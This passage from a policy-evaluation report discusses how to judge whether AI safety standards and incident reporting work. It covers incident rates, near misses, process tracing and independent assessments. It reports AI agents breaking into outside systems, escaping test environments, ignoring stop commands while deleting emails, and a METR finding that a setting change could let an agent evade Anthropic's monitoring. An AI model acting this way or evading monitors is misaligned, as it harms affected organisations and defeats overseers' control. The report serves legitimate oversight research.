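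The EU's rules cover more kinds of incidents. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies that signed the Code of Practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must also report serious harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers for a day without injuring anyone, the incident might therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California. However, the Code does not settle the criteria for reporting, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*.

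The AI Act has a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, a category that includes some of the AI used in hiring, education and policing. The EU has postponed the obligations for most of these systems until 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). There will probably be few reports on high-risk systems before these dates.

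Definitions of reportable incidents can stay vague for years. Four years after the United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, nobody had settled which incidents were "critical" enough to report (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Until a regulator decides which incidents count, two companies can have the same kind of incident and only one might report it.

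### Disclosures by developers, victims and researchers

A developer that publishes its own incidents decides what counts as one, and it cannot publish incidents it never noticed. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. If California added this requirement, developers would probably find more incidents even if their models behaved as before.

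Outside pressure also affects disclosure. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI while the company was revealing more cases of agents getting out of control. Companies under investigation have reasons both to be franker than usual and to say as little as possible. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

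Victims sometimes publish their own reports. In late October 2026, AI agents in a safety test run by the firm Trajectory Labs attacked the website of the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch described the events but did not name the models or their developers, because it had not verified which ones were involved. This was fair to the developers, but an evaluator cannot tell from the report whether the models came from a company that follows a given standard.

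Other reports concern flaws, which are weaknesses that may not have harmed anyone yet. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and many AI researchers did not know that some of the systems existed. One flaw can affect several companies' models, so a researcher may have to report it several times, and anyone adding up the reports would count it more than once. Longpre and colleagues built a form that sends one standardised report to several recipients, which should make duplicates easier to spot.

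### Counts, rates and denominators

The Incident Database's entries for May to July 2026 include at least six about Waymo's robotaxis and two about those of its competitor Zoox. Waymo's cars drive far more, so these numbers say nothing about which company is safer. To compare them, an evaluator needs a rate:

incident rate = number of incidents / amount of exposure

For general-purpose AI, the exposure could be the number of users, the number of deployments (separate products or organisations that use a model) or the hours that agents spend working. The choice can decide the verdict. In this invented example, incidents rise from 10 to 15 in a year:

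| Measure of exposure | First year | Second year | Change in the incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 120 million | up 25% |
| Deployments | 5,000 | 7,500 | none |
| Agent hours | 50 million | 200 million | down 63% |

The denominator of an incident rate should match how the harm happens. Harms that arise in conversation, such as a chatbot encouraging someone's delusions, are best counted per user, and mistakes in setting up a product are best counted per deployment. Break-ins by agents are best counted per agent hour, including hours spent in testing and internal use, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation. None of these denominators works well for weapons, where the relevant exposure is the number of people trying to build one.

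Agent hours are an imperfect measure of exposure because an agent that works twice as fast has twice as many opportunities per hour to do damage. The number of actions an agent takes might be a better measure. Developers have these figures, and a standard could require them to report exposure along with incidents.

Evaluators need both the number of incidents and the rate, because a rate can also hide a benefit. If a standard led a developer to keep its most dangerous agent off the market, the number of incidents would fall, but the rate for the remaining agents might stay the same.

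### Crashes per mile

Automated driving has better exposure data than any other part of AI. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, used these data in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* to compare the company's crash rates with those of human drivers for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. They took the crashes from reports that the US road safety regulator requires, and the mileage from figures Waymo publishes.

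By the end of January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without anyone behind the wheel. At intersections, they had 96 percent fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles than human drivers would have had over that distance (interval 87 to 99 percent). They had 91 percent fewer intersection collisions in which an airbag deployed (76 to 98 percent).

These rates are usable for several reasons. Whether an airbag deployed is much less open to interpretation than whether a model has lost "control". Waymo has to report crashes to a regulator, so it cannot choose only the flattering ones. The benchmark excludes roads on which Waymo doesn't drive, which matters because motorways and city streets have very different crash rates. The mileage is the weakest part because it comes from the company being evaluated, though the company would struggle to hide large errors from a regulator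 that asked for the vehicle logs.

But the study compares robotaxis with human drivers, so it does not measure the effect of any safety standard. To evaluate a new rule for robotaxis, researchers would need a difference-in-differences study of crashes per mile that accounts for software updates that would have made the cars safer anyway.

A similar rate for AI agents might be the number of outside computer systems they enter without permission per million agent hours. The organisations that own those systems could confirm the break-ins, and auditors could check the agent hours. No public source reports such a rate.

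### When a safer industry reports more incidents

A standard can reduce incidents and raise the number on record at the same time. Suppose true incidents fall from 40 a year to 20 after a standard takes effect. The standard also requires reporting, so the share of incidents that companies report rises from 25 to 75 percent:

recorded incidents = true incidents × share reported

before: 40 × 0.25 = 10

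after: 20 × 0.75 = 15

If a standard halves the true number of incidents but triples the share that companies report, recorded incidents will rise by half. A comparison group would not correct this error, because only the companies under the standard have started to report more. A difference-in-differences analysis would wrongly show that the standard did harm.

The US Chemical Safety Board requires chemical plants to report any accidental release that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned* states that the board received 46 reports in three months, and that an official described reporting as "at an all-time high". The official's wording suggests better compliance, but there could equally have been more accidents.

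An evaluator who can estimate a range for the share of incidents that get reported may still reach a conclusion. For example, the share might be between 20 and 30 percent before the standard and between 60 and 90 percent afterwards. The 10 incidents recorded before the standard would then imply between 33 and 50 actual incidents, and the 15 recorded afterwards would imply between 17 and 25. These ranges don't overlap, so actual incidents would have fallen even though both shares are very uncertain.

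Two independent lists can help estimate the share of incidents that are reported. Suppose developers report 20 break-ins by their agents in a year, the victims report 15, and 10 are on both lists. The developers have reported 10 of the 15 that the victims know about, or two thirds. If they reported the same share of all break-ins, the true total is 20 / (2/3) = 30. This estimate is too low if spectacular break-ins tend to appear on both lists and minor ones on neither, which seems likely. Somebody also has to match the reports case by case. California's Office of Emergency Services could do this because it receives reports from both developers and the public, but outsiders could not do it from an anonymised summary.

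Another option is to use a record that the standard does not affect. The study of random inspections in California, for example, used workers' compensation claims rather than employers' own injury logs. For AI agents, insurance claims by organisations that were hacked might serve the same purpose.

### A quiet year

The most serious incidents are the hardest to hide, so reporting is less of a problem for them. But there are so few that chance dominates the numbers. If incidents happen independently at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none is:

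chance of no incidents = e^(−expected number)

Suppose serious incidents happen twice a year on average, and none happens in the first year under a new standard. Even if the standard changed nothing, the chance of this is e⁻², or 13.5 percent. The chance falls to 5 percent after about 18 months without an incident, when about three would have been expected. If incidents happen only once every ten years on average, this takes about 30 years.

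A year without incidents is some evidence that a standard worked. If the standard had halved the incident rate, the chance of such a year would be 37 percent, which is 2.7 times the chance if it had done nothing. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now put the chance that the standard halved the rate at 73 percent.

A standard that halves the incident rate will usually not produce a long period without incidents. If incidents fell from two a year to one, an evaluator would need about ten years of data for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, and few AI standards will stay unchanged that long.

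These calculations are optimistic for two reasons. First, they assume the evaluator knows the old rate. If the figure of two a year comes from four incidents in two years, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 a year. At 0.5, a year with no incidents is more likely than not.

Second, AI incidents may not be independent. Thousands of organisations can use the same model, so one fault can cause several incidents. If the two expected incidents always came as a pair, the chance of a year with no incidents would be 37 percent instead of 13.5 percent, even if the underlying rate had not changed.

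Even Waymo's mileage is too small to compare its rate of fatal crashes reliably with that of human drivers. The United States has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cover Waymo's 56.7 million miles without a death about half the time.

### Near misses

Near misses are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. They are more common than disasters, so evaluators can detect a change in their rate sooner. For example, if there are usually 40 near misses a year, the chance of seeing 20 or fewer in a given year would be less than one in 2,000 if the underlying rate had not changed.

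In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If the ratio were fixed, reducing minor accidents would also reduce major injuries.

Critics object that small accidents and disasters often have different causes. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. The Baker panel, which investigated safety at BP's US refineries, found that the company had mistaken falling rates of personal injuries, such as slips and cuts, for a sign that its processes were safe. Those injuries had little to do with the risk of an explosion.

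This objection applies more to some AI risks than to others. Atherton's list includes a February 2026 incident in which an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's director of AI alignment despite commands to stop. An agent that ignores a command to stop deleting emails could also ignore one when far more is at stake, so this near miss plausibly shares a cause with a possible disaster. Fabricated citations in court filings probably do not, although the same models can produce them. Accidental escapes by agents are also weak evidence about the risk from terrorists who want help with a virus.

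This method would work worst for a model that deliberately hid its actions, because the model might cause a disaster before anyone noticed a near miss. A fall in recorded near misses could then mean either that models had become safer or that they had become better at hiding what they do.

Evaluators can partly answer the objection by sorting near misses according to which safeguards failed. When an agent breaks out of a test, the relevant safeguards might be the isolation of the test environment, the monitoring, and the ability to shut the agent down. A breakout is more alarming if the monitoring failed as well as the isolation, and such breakouts should become rarer if the standard is working.

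SB 53 currently captures few near misses because most of its incident categories require actual harm. This may change, since *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes to expand incident reporting after dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Near misses are the easiest incidents to keep quiet, so the share of them that gets reported will probably change more than the share of disasters.

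### Standards and fast-changing models

Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment expect incidents to become more frequent and consequential as AI improves. A standard could therefore work well while incidents increase. Suppose that within two years agent hours quadruple, more capable agents cause twice as many incidents per hour as they otherwise would, the standard halves that rate, and the share reported rises by half:

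4 × 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 6

Suppose recorded incidents rise sixfold but would have risen twelvefold without the standard's effect on safety. An evaluator can find this out only by separately estimating how exposure, capability and the completeness of reporting affected the count. Exposure data can supply the first estimate, and independent lists of incidents can help with the last. The effect of capability is the hardest to estimate because the newest models are usually the first to be both more capable and subject to the latest version of a standard.

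One way round this is to compare incidents that the standard targets with incidents that it does not. A rule about isolating test environments should reduce escapes from tests but not accidental deletions of customers' files by agents. Suppose escapes fall from 20 a year to 18 while accidental deletions rise from 20 to 36. If escapes would otherwise have grown as fast as deletions, the rule has halved them. This estimate assumes that changes in use, capability and reporting affect both kinds of incident equally. It would be wrong if, for example, the rule made companies report a larger share of escapes but not of deletions.

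Changes in the definition of an incident can also make the comparison misleading. If California expands reporting, the total will jump in the first year regardless of whether safety improves. The state could avoid this problem by marking which new reports would also have counted under the old definition. Evaluators could then continue the old series alongside the new one.

The record of a single incident can sometimes reveal a weakness in a standard. The Hugging Face break-in showed that SB 53's reporting rules could miss a serious loss of control. If an agent escaped from a test environment that met every requirement of an isolation rule, that one escape would show that the requirements were insufficient. But judging whether the rule had made the escape less likely or less damaging would require details that incident databases rarely contain, such as what the developer's staff knew and when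 they intervened.

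## Inside assessments and the tracing of single cases

An evaluator usually has to go inside the company to find out what a developer's staff knew and when they intervened. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call this an embedded assessment in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Independent evaluators get about the same access as an employee to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Nuclear power has long used similar arrangements, and the US regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant.

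### What evaluators can see from inside

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring the AI agents it uses internally. The monitoring covered only activity that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from its coding tool, Claude Code. METR found that changing one setting made the software mislabel an agent's activity, so the agent would probably escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

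Suppose a framework promised that the company would monitor its internal agents. A researcher scoring public documents would have given Anthropic credit for keeping that promise, since the monitoring system existed and staff were running it. But an agent could get around the system, and it took someone with access to the live system to discover this.

Charnock and colleagues describe how evaluators can test the systems, question the staff and read internal records, then check each source against the others. For example, a written policy might require staff to review every alert within a day, while the logs show that reviews take a week. An engineer might then explain that half the team moved to another project in the spring. Internal records are especially useful for studying causes because their dates help establish what people knew before they made a decision.

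Inside access also introduces distortions. Staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see. If the company decides when an assessment happens, it may invite evaluators only when it expects a good result, which is another selection effect. A fixed schedule avoids this but gives the company time to prepare. Unannounced visits are harder to prepare for, though vetting evaluators and issuing them secure laptops takes time. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. This arrangement would also provide a baseline for evaluating a new standard.

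METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face break-in during a short visit to OpenAI, which lasted six days instead of the planned two. They could ask how OpenAI had put its data together and request a fuller set of transcripts, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Because an inquiry like this starts with a failure, it is also poorly suited to estimating how often the same safeguards succeed.

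### Why a low risk may owe little to a standard

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Anthropic argues that the models probably cannot do much harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop some of the remaining harm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR using Anthropic's internal version of the report, with no wider access. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that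 its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for a low risk matters a great deal when someone wants to credit a standard with it. As a simplification, risk is the product of three probabilities:

risk = P(model is able to cause a catastrophe) × P(it tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

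The table uses invented figures and assumes that a standard is the only reason for the safeguards.

| | Able | Tries | Safeguards fail | Risk | Risk without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| In two years | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% | 10% |

This year's risk is low with or without the standard, which lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points. In two years the risk is 50 times higher, even though the company complies just as fully and the safeguards work just as well. An evaluator who credited the standard with this year's 0.1 percent risk would expect the risk to stay that low. The standard's effect is the gap between the last two columns, which nobody can work out from the total risk alone. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence that Anthropic's framework works. It isn't evidence that the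 framework fails either, since the safeguards may become valuable once models are more capable.

### Who pays, who edits and who can end the arrangement

An evaluator inside a company depends on that company for access. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The update announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings. It can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls into them.

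The terms of METR's assessments have varied. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model without payment and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report discloses.

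By contrast, METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. But other researchers cannot check how METR drew those conclusions from the evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

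Information that a company withholds can affect how outsiders judge its compliance. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a framework's duties began at a factor of two, an outsider reading the public version would conclude that the company was below the threshold, while an insider would conclude that nobody could tell. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's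 early warning threshold.

METR's critics doubt that it can be independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. It has only about 35 employees, and it has disclosed that some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges's most practical point is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that others have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long been concerned about AI.

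METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In May, METR (2026) published a finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. An evaluator afraid of losing access would be less likely to publish that. Still, the finding did Anthropic little harm, and METR has not yet had to publish a finding that would stop a major release.

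Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, think the problem lies more in how evaluations are set up than in any one evaluator. Companies largely decide who tests their models, what the testers examine and what they can publish. Evaluators who are paid for the work have a conflict of interest, and even unpaid ones may face limits on what they can report. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the payer from the evaluator, and they discuss a common fund as a way to do this. The Gujarat audit experiment gives the idea some support.

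The law is starting to change this arrangement. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state certify verification organisations, but no developer has to use one. Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators between companies and making them wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed. Both measures would reduce the expertise available in a field that has very little of it.

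### How to trace the cause of a single decision

Even an evaluator who had read every document at Anthropic could not observe what the company would have done without its framework. Process tracing is a way of reasoning about this from a single case. The evaluator lists the rival explanations of a decision, including the one in which the standard made no difference, and asks how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation. With two explanations, the arithmetic is:

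odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the standard changed the decision / its probability if the standard did not)

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a company delays a release by a month after its model crosses a threshold in its framework. Either the framework caused the delay, or the company would have waited anyway because its engineers needed the month to fix faults. The evaluator starts by giving each explanation a 50 percent chance, then looks for three pieces of evidence.

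| Evidence | Probability if the framework caused the delay | Probability if it did not | Chance that the framework caused it, if the evidence turns up | The same chance, if a full search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public announcement cites the framework | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Staff tested the model against the threshold before the decision | 98% | 50% | 66% | 4% |
| An earlier message says the model is ready but the framework forbids release | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

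If nobody had measured the model against the threshold before the decision, the threshold could hardly have caused the delay, and the chance that the framework explanation is right would fall to 4 percent. Evidence that someone did measure it adds little support, because the company might run such tests routinely. Political scientists call this a hoop test, since an explanation must pass it to remain plausible.

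The message is the opposite kind of test, called a smoking-gun test. Finding it would nearly prove the framework explanation, because people would be unlikely to write it if faults were the real reason. Not finding it would hardly weaken that explanation, since people often make decisions in conversation and never write such a sentence down. The announcement is much weaker evidence than either of the other two, because companies like to cite their frameworks whatever the reason for a delay.

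The evaluator can multiply the ratios for separate pieces of evidence. The announcement and the message together give odds of 1.5 × 20, or 30 to 1, which is 97 percent. Multiplying is correct only if the two are independent within each explanation. For example, an announcement and an interview in which the chief executive repeats it count as one piece of evidence.

The probabilities are judgements, so two evaluators can reach different results from the same documents. It helps if they write down their probabilities before they look at the evidence and then show where they disagree. They also have to allow for the company's control over what they see. A company that wants credit for its framework will readily hand over messages that mention it, so finding one in a folder that the company prepared is weaker evidence than finding one in a random sample of messages. Both explanations may also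 be partly true. The framework could have caused one week of the delay and the faults the other three.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High in cybersecurity. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the case against the company, drawing on the work of the Midas Project, which tracks violations of AI safety policies. In this account, the High rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on a later page that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

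OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the misalignment safeguards were meant to apply only to a model that also showed long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without help. It added that it had no robust way to test for such autonomy. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. No independent body could settle the matter before the release.

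Whether OpenAI followed its framework is a separate question from whether the framework changed its decision. OpenAI could have broken the framework's rule on misalignment and still have added cybersecurity protections because of the framework.

The case of the misalignment safeguards has at least three possible explanations. OpenAI may always have understood the rule narrowly. It may have adopted the narrow reading because the broad one would have delayed the release. Or nobody may have noticed the problem until the safety report was almost finished. The last two rows of the table list evidence that an inside evaluator could look for.

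| Evidence | Always read the rule narrowly | Narrowed the reading to avoid a delay | Noticed the problem too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety report admits that the measures may seem to fall short | Likely | Possible | Likely |
| Outside critics find the text clear | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| A memo from before the model's tests states the narrow reading | Likely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
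| Staff discuss which reading would allow release on time | Very unlikely | Likely | Possible |

The public evidence gives little reason to prefer any of the three explanations. OpenAI's statement doesn't help much. SB 53 had taken effect the month before, and a company that admits to breaking its own framework risks a fine, so its lawyers would probably have preferred the word "ambiguous" whichever explanation is true. The early memo would nearly prove OpenAI's account, and an internal plan from 2025 that applied the misalignment safeguards to every model rated High would nearly rule it out.

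To show that the framework changed what OpenAI did about cybersecurity, an evaluator would need launch plans from before and after the High rating. If the first plan lacked the protections and staff cited the framework when they added them, that would be strong evidence. The main rival explanation is that OpenAI would have protected the model anyway, because its use by hackers could lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. The rating itself is slight evidence that the framework had an effect, since a company that didn't care about its framework could have found a reason to rate the model lower. But a High rating commits the company to little if it can interpret away the duties that come with it.

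OpenAI's reading also creates a problem if the company has no robust test for long-range autonomy, because it then cannot show that a model lacks this capability. A rule that depends on this capability would rarely change a decision unless the company applied the safeguards whenever it was unsure.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted the time to improve its security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

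If a written standard required the delay, a rule in force in November must have called for one. The explanation seems to fail this hoop test. Anthropic had removed its unilateral pause commitments in February. It also has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy SB 53, which Gallagher describes as defining levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an October exchange in which Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. A company that has kept its flexibility can slow down when it wants to, but in that case the written policy did not cause the delay.

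A weaker version of the explanation is more plausible. Anthropic's scaling policy still governs its risk reports, and METR published critical reviews of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. Writing the reports and having outsiders review them may have persuaded Anthropic's leaders to wait, even though no rule obliged them to. The dates are consistent with this, but the wish to slow down was older than the reviews. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had by then reported slowing some of their training after a series of incidents.

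Other explanations fit the public facts at least as well. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company raises the bar for its competitors by showing that responsible development is possible. One would expect a visible delay from that strategy with or without a written standard. Anthropic was also under pressure from critics and from bills in Congress, and it had filed to sell shares to the public. The computers or the data may also not have been ready.

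Several records could separate these explanations:

- A training schedule from the summer would show whether there was a delay at all. If Anthropic had planned to start in January anyway, there is nothing to explain.
- Technical records would show whether the run could have started in November.
- Minutes would show who first proposed the delay and what they were responding to. A recommendation to wait that came out of the risk report process, before the leaders had discussed the idea, would be close to a smoking gun for the weaker version.
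- The conditions for starting in January would show what governs the decision now. If Anthropic has written down which security and alignment tests it must pass first, and waits longer if it fails one, a written standard is at work. If the run starts on the planned day whatever the results, the decision looks more like a one-off judgement by its leaders.

METR's team inside Anthropic might be able to see all of these, but Anthropic would want to redact information like a training schedule. On the public evidence, the leaders' judgement explains the delay better than any written standard.

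A standard that caused such a delay might still have achieved little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI may develop, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Process tracing can show that a standard made a difference to a decision, but other methods are needed to estimate how much it affected risk.

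### What works, for whom and why

Realist evaluation assumes that a standard has effects only through people's responses to it, and that these responses differ from place to place. The evaluator therefore looks for combinations of a context, a mechanism (the response that the standard produces) and an outcome.

Madsen and colleagues used this approach in 2020 to review OHSAS 18001, the workplace safety standard whose measured effects differ so much between countries. They drew three programme theories, or accounts of why the standard ought to work, from 18 papers with suitable evidence, and called them operational, institutional and compliance. They then identified five combinations of context, mechanism and outcome, named after integration, learning, motivation, translation and attention. They concluded that the standard succeeds only where certain contexts and mechanisms occur together.

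A standard may work by drawing managers' attention to safety. In a firm whose senior managers care about the certificate, an approaching audit plausibly makes them spend time on safety and deal with hazards they had been ignoring. In a firm that leaves the audit to a single safety officer, the same audit may produce only tidier paperwork. Both firms hold the same certificate, so a statistical study that averages over them could find a large effect in one country and none in another simply because the mix of firms differs.

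This helps someone revise a standard because it points to what needs to change. It is also easy to abuse, because an evaluator with enough contexts to choose from can explain away any failure afterwards, and 18 papers allow many explanations. A proposed combination deserves more confidence once it has correctly predicted results in firms the evaluator had not yet studied.

Anthropic's former pause commitment is a good candidate for this kind of analysis. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could mean pausing while competitors carried on, so staff had a strong reason to find the model below it, and the safeguards might then never begin. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure,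 so the last step remains unproven.

The same commitment might work as intended if every competitor faced it, or if outsiders did the measuring. An evaluator could test the effect of outside measurement by checking whether an unusual number of results land just below the thresholds when companies measure their own models, but not when outsiders do.

### Contribution analysis

A frontier developer may face several standards at once, along with lawsuits and anxious customers, and it may be impossible to say which of them caused a change. An evaluator can instead use contribution analysis to judge whether a standard was one of the causes. The evaluator takes the standard's theory of change, collects evidence for each step, and considers what else could have produced the same result. The evaluator then writes an account of how the standard contributed, shows it to people likely to disagree, and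 gathers more evidence where the account is weakest.

For the hypothetical outside-testing rule, the account might be that developers hired evaluators because of the rule, the evaluators found serious faults, and the developers repaired them before release, but that the Hugging Face break-in had already made developers more willing to spend money on repairs. A legislature would learn from this account that the rule played a part, but not how large a part.

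The method's weakness is that a standard can nearly always be given some of the credit, so anyone using it should state at the start what would rule out a contribution. If developers had signed contracts with the evaluators before anyone proposed the rule, or if they repaired only faults their own staff had already scheduled for repair, the conclusion should be that the rule contributed nothing to those repairs.

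## Choosing among designs and combining their results

Contribution analysis can show that a standard played a part in a change, but a legislature deciding whether to keep the standard will usually want to know more. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance to departments on evaluation, distinguishes process evaluation (how officials carried out the policy), impact evaluation (what difference it made) and value-for-money evaluation (whether it was a good use of resources). The table splits these into five questions.

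| Question | Suitable designs | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Did developers follow the standard? | Scores of public documents, audits, assessments inside the company | Whether they would have done the same anyway |
| Did their practice change? | The same measurements before and after the standard, at the same companies | What caused the change |
| Did the standard cause the change? | Randomised experiments or comparisons with non-adopters; process tracing if there are very few companies | How the standard worked; with process tracing, how large the effect was |
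| Why did it work or fail? | Interviews, internal records, realist evaluation, contribution analysis | The size of the effect |
| Was it worth the cost? | Cost-effectiveness or cost-benefit analysis | Benefits that nobody can price |

### Working out whether a standard is worth its cost

Suppose that under the hypothetical outside-testing rule each test costs $2 million, including the developer's staff time, and developers release 12 models a year. The rule then costs $24 million a year, not counting the cost of any delays. If it lowers the success rate of attacks by 7 percentage points, each point costs about $3.4 million a year. A legislature could use this cost-effectiveness analysis to compare the rule with another way of reducing successful attacks, such as larger rewards for people who report faults.

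The cost per point cannot be more precise than the estimate of the effect. If that estimate has a margin of error of 6 points, the cost per point could be anywhere from $1.8 million to $24 million.

A cost-benefit analysis also puts a dollar value on the benefits. To prevent $24 million of expected damage a year, the rule would have to cut the annual probability of a $1 billion incident (SB 53's threshold for property damage) by 2.4 percentage points. For a $100 billion incident, a cut of 0.024 points would be enough. Nobody could measure a change that small, so the conclusion would depend on expert forecasts.

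The UK government advises evaluators to start from observed data. If they report a ratio of benefits to costs, they should also report the benefits they could not value in money. The government also recommends comparing actual costs with the forecasts officials made when they proposed the policy. If developers had predicted $10 million per test and the real figure was $2 million, legislators could treat the developers' next forecast more sceptically.

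### Conditions that rule designs out

The question narrows the choice of design, and practical conditions narrow it further.

| Condition | What it rules out or weakens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about ten developers | Experiments that randomise developers, matching, regression discontinuity | Randomising audits or users, synthetic control, process tracing |
| No baseline data | Difference-in-differences, synthetic control | Cutoff comparisons, reconstruction from dated internal records |
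| Every company starts on the same day | Comparisons of early and late starters | Comparisons with companies outside the rule, long time series |
| No access to companies | Inside assessments, most process tracing | Public documents, outside tests of released models |
| A standard that keeps changing | Any design that needs years of data on one version | Separate studies of each version, theory-based methods |
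| A decision due within months | Studies of harm, trials with long follow-up | Checks on adoption and compliance, quick reviews of existing research |
| Little money | Most new trials and surveys | Studies of data that somebody already collects |

The UK government lists signs that a study with a control or comparison group will be difficult, and SB 53 shows most of them. The law largely consolidates what the large developers were already doing, it took effect for all of them at once, and it overlaps with other rules.

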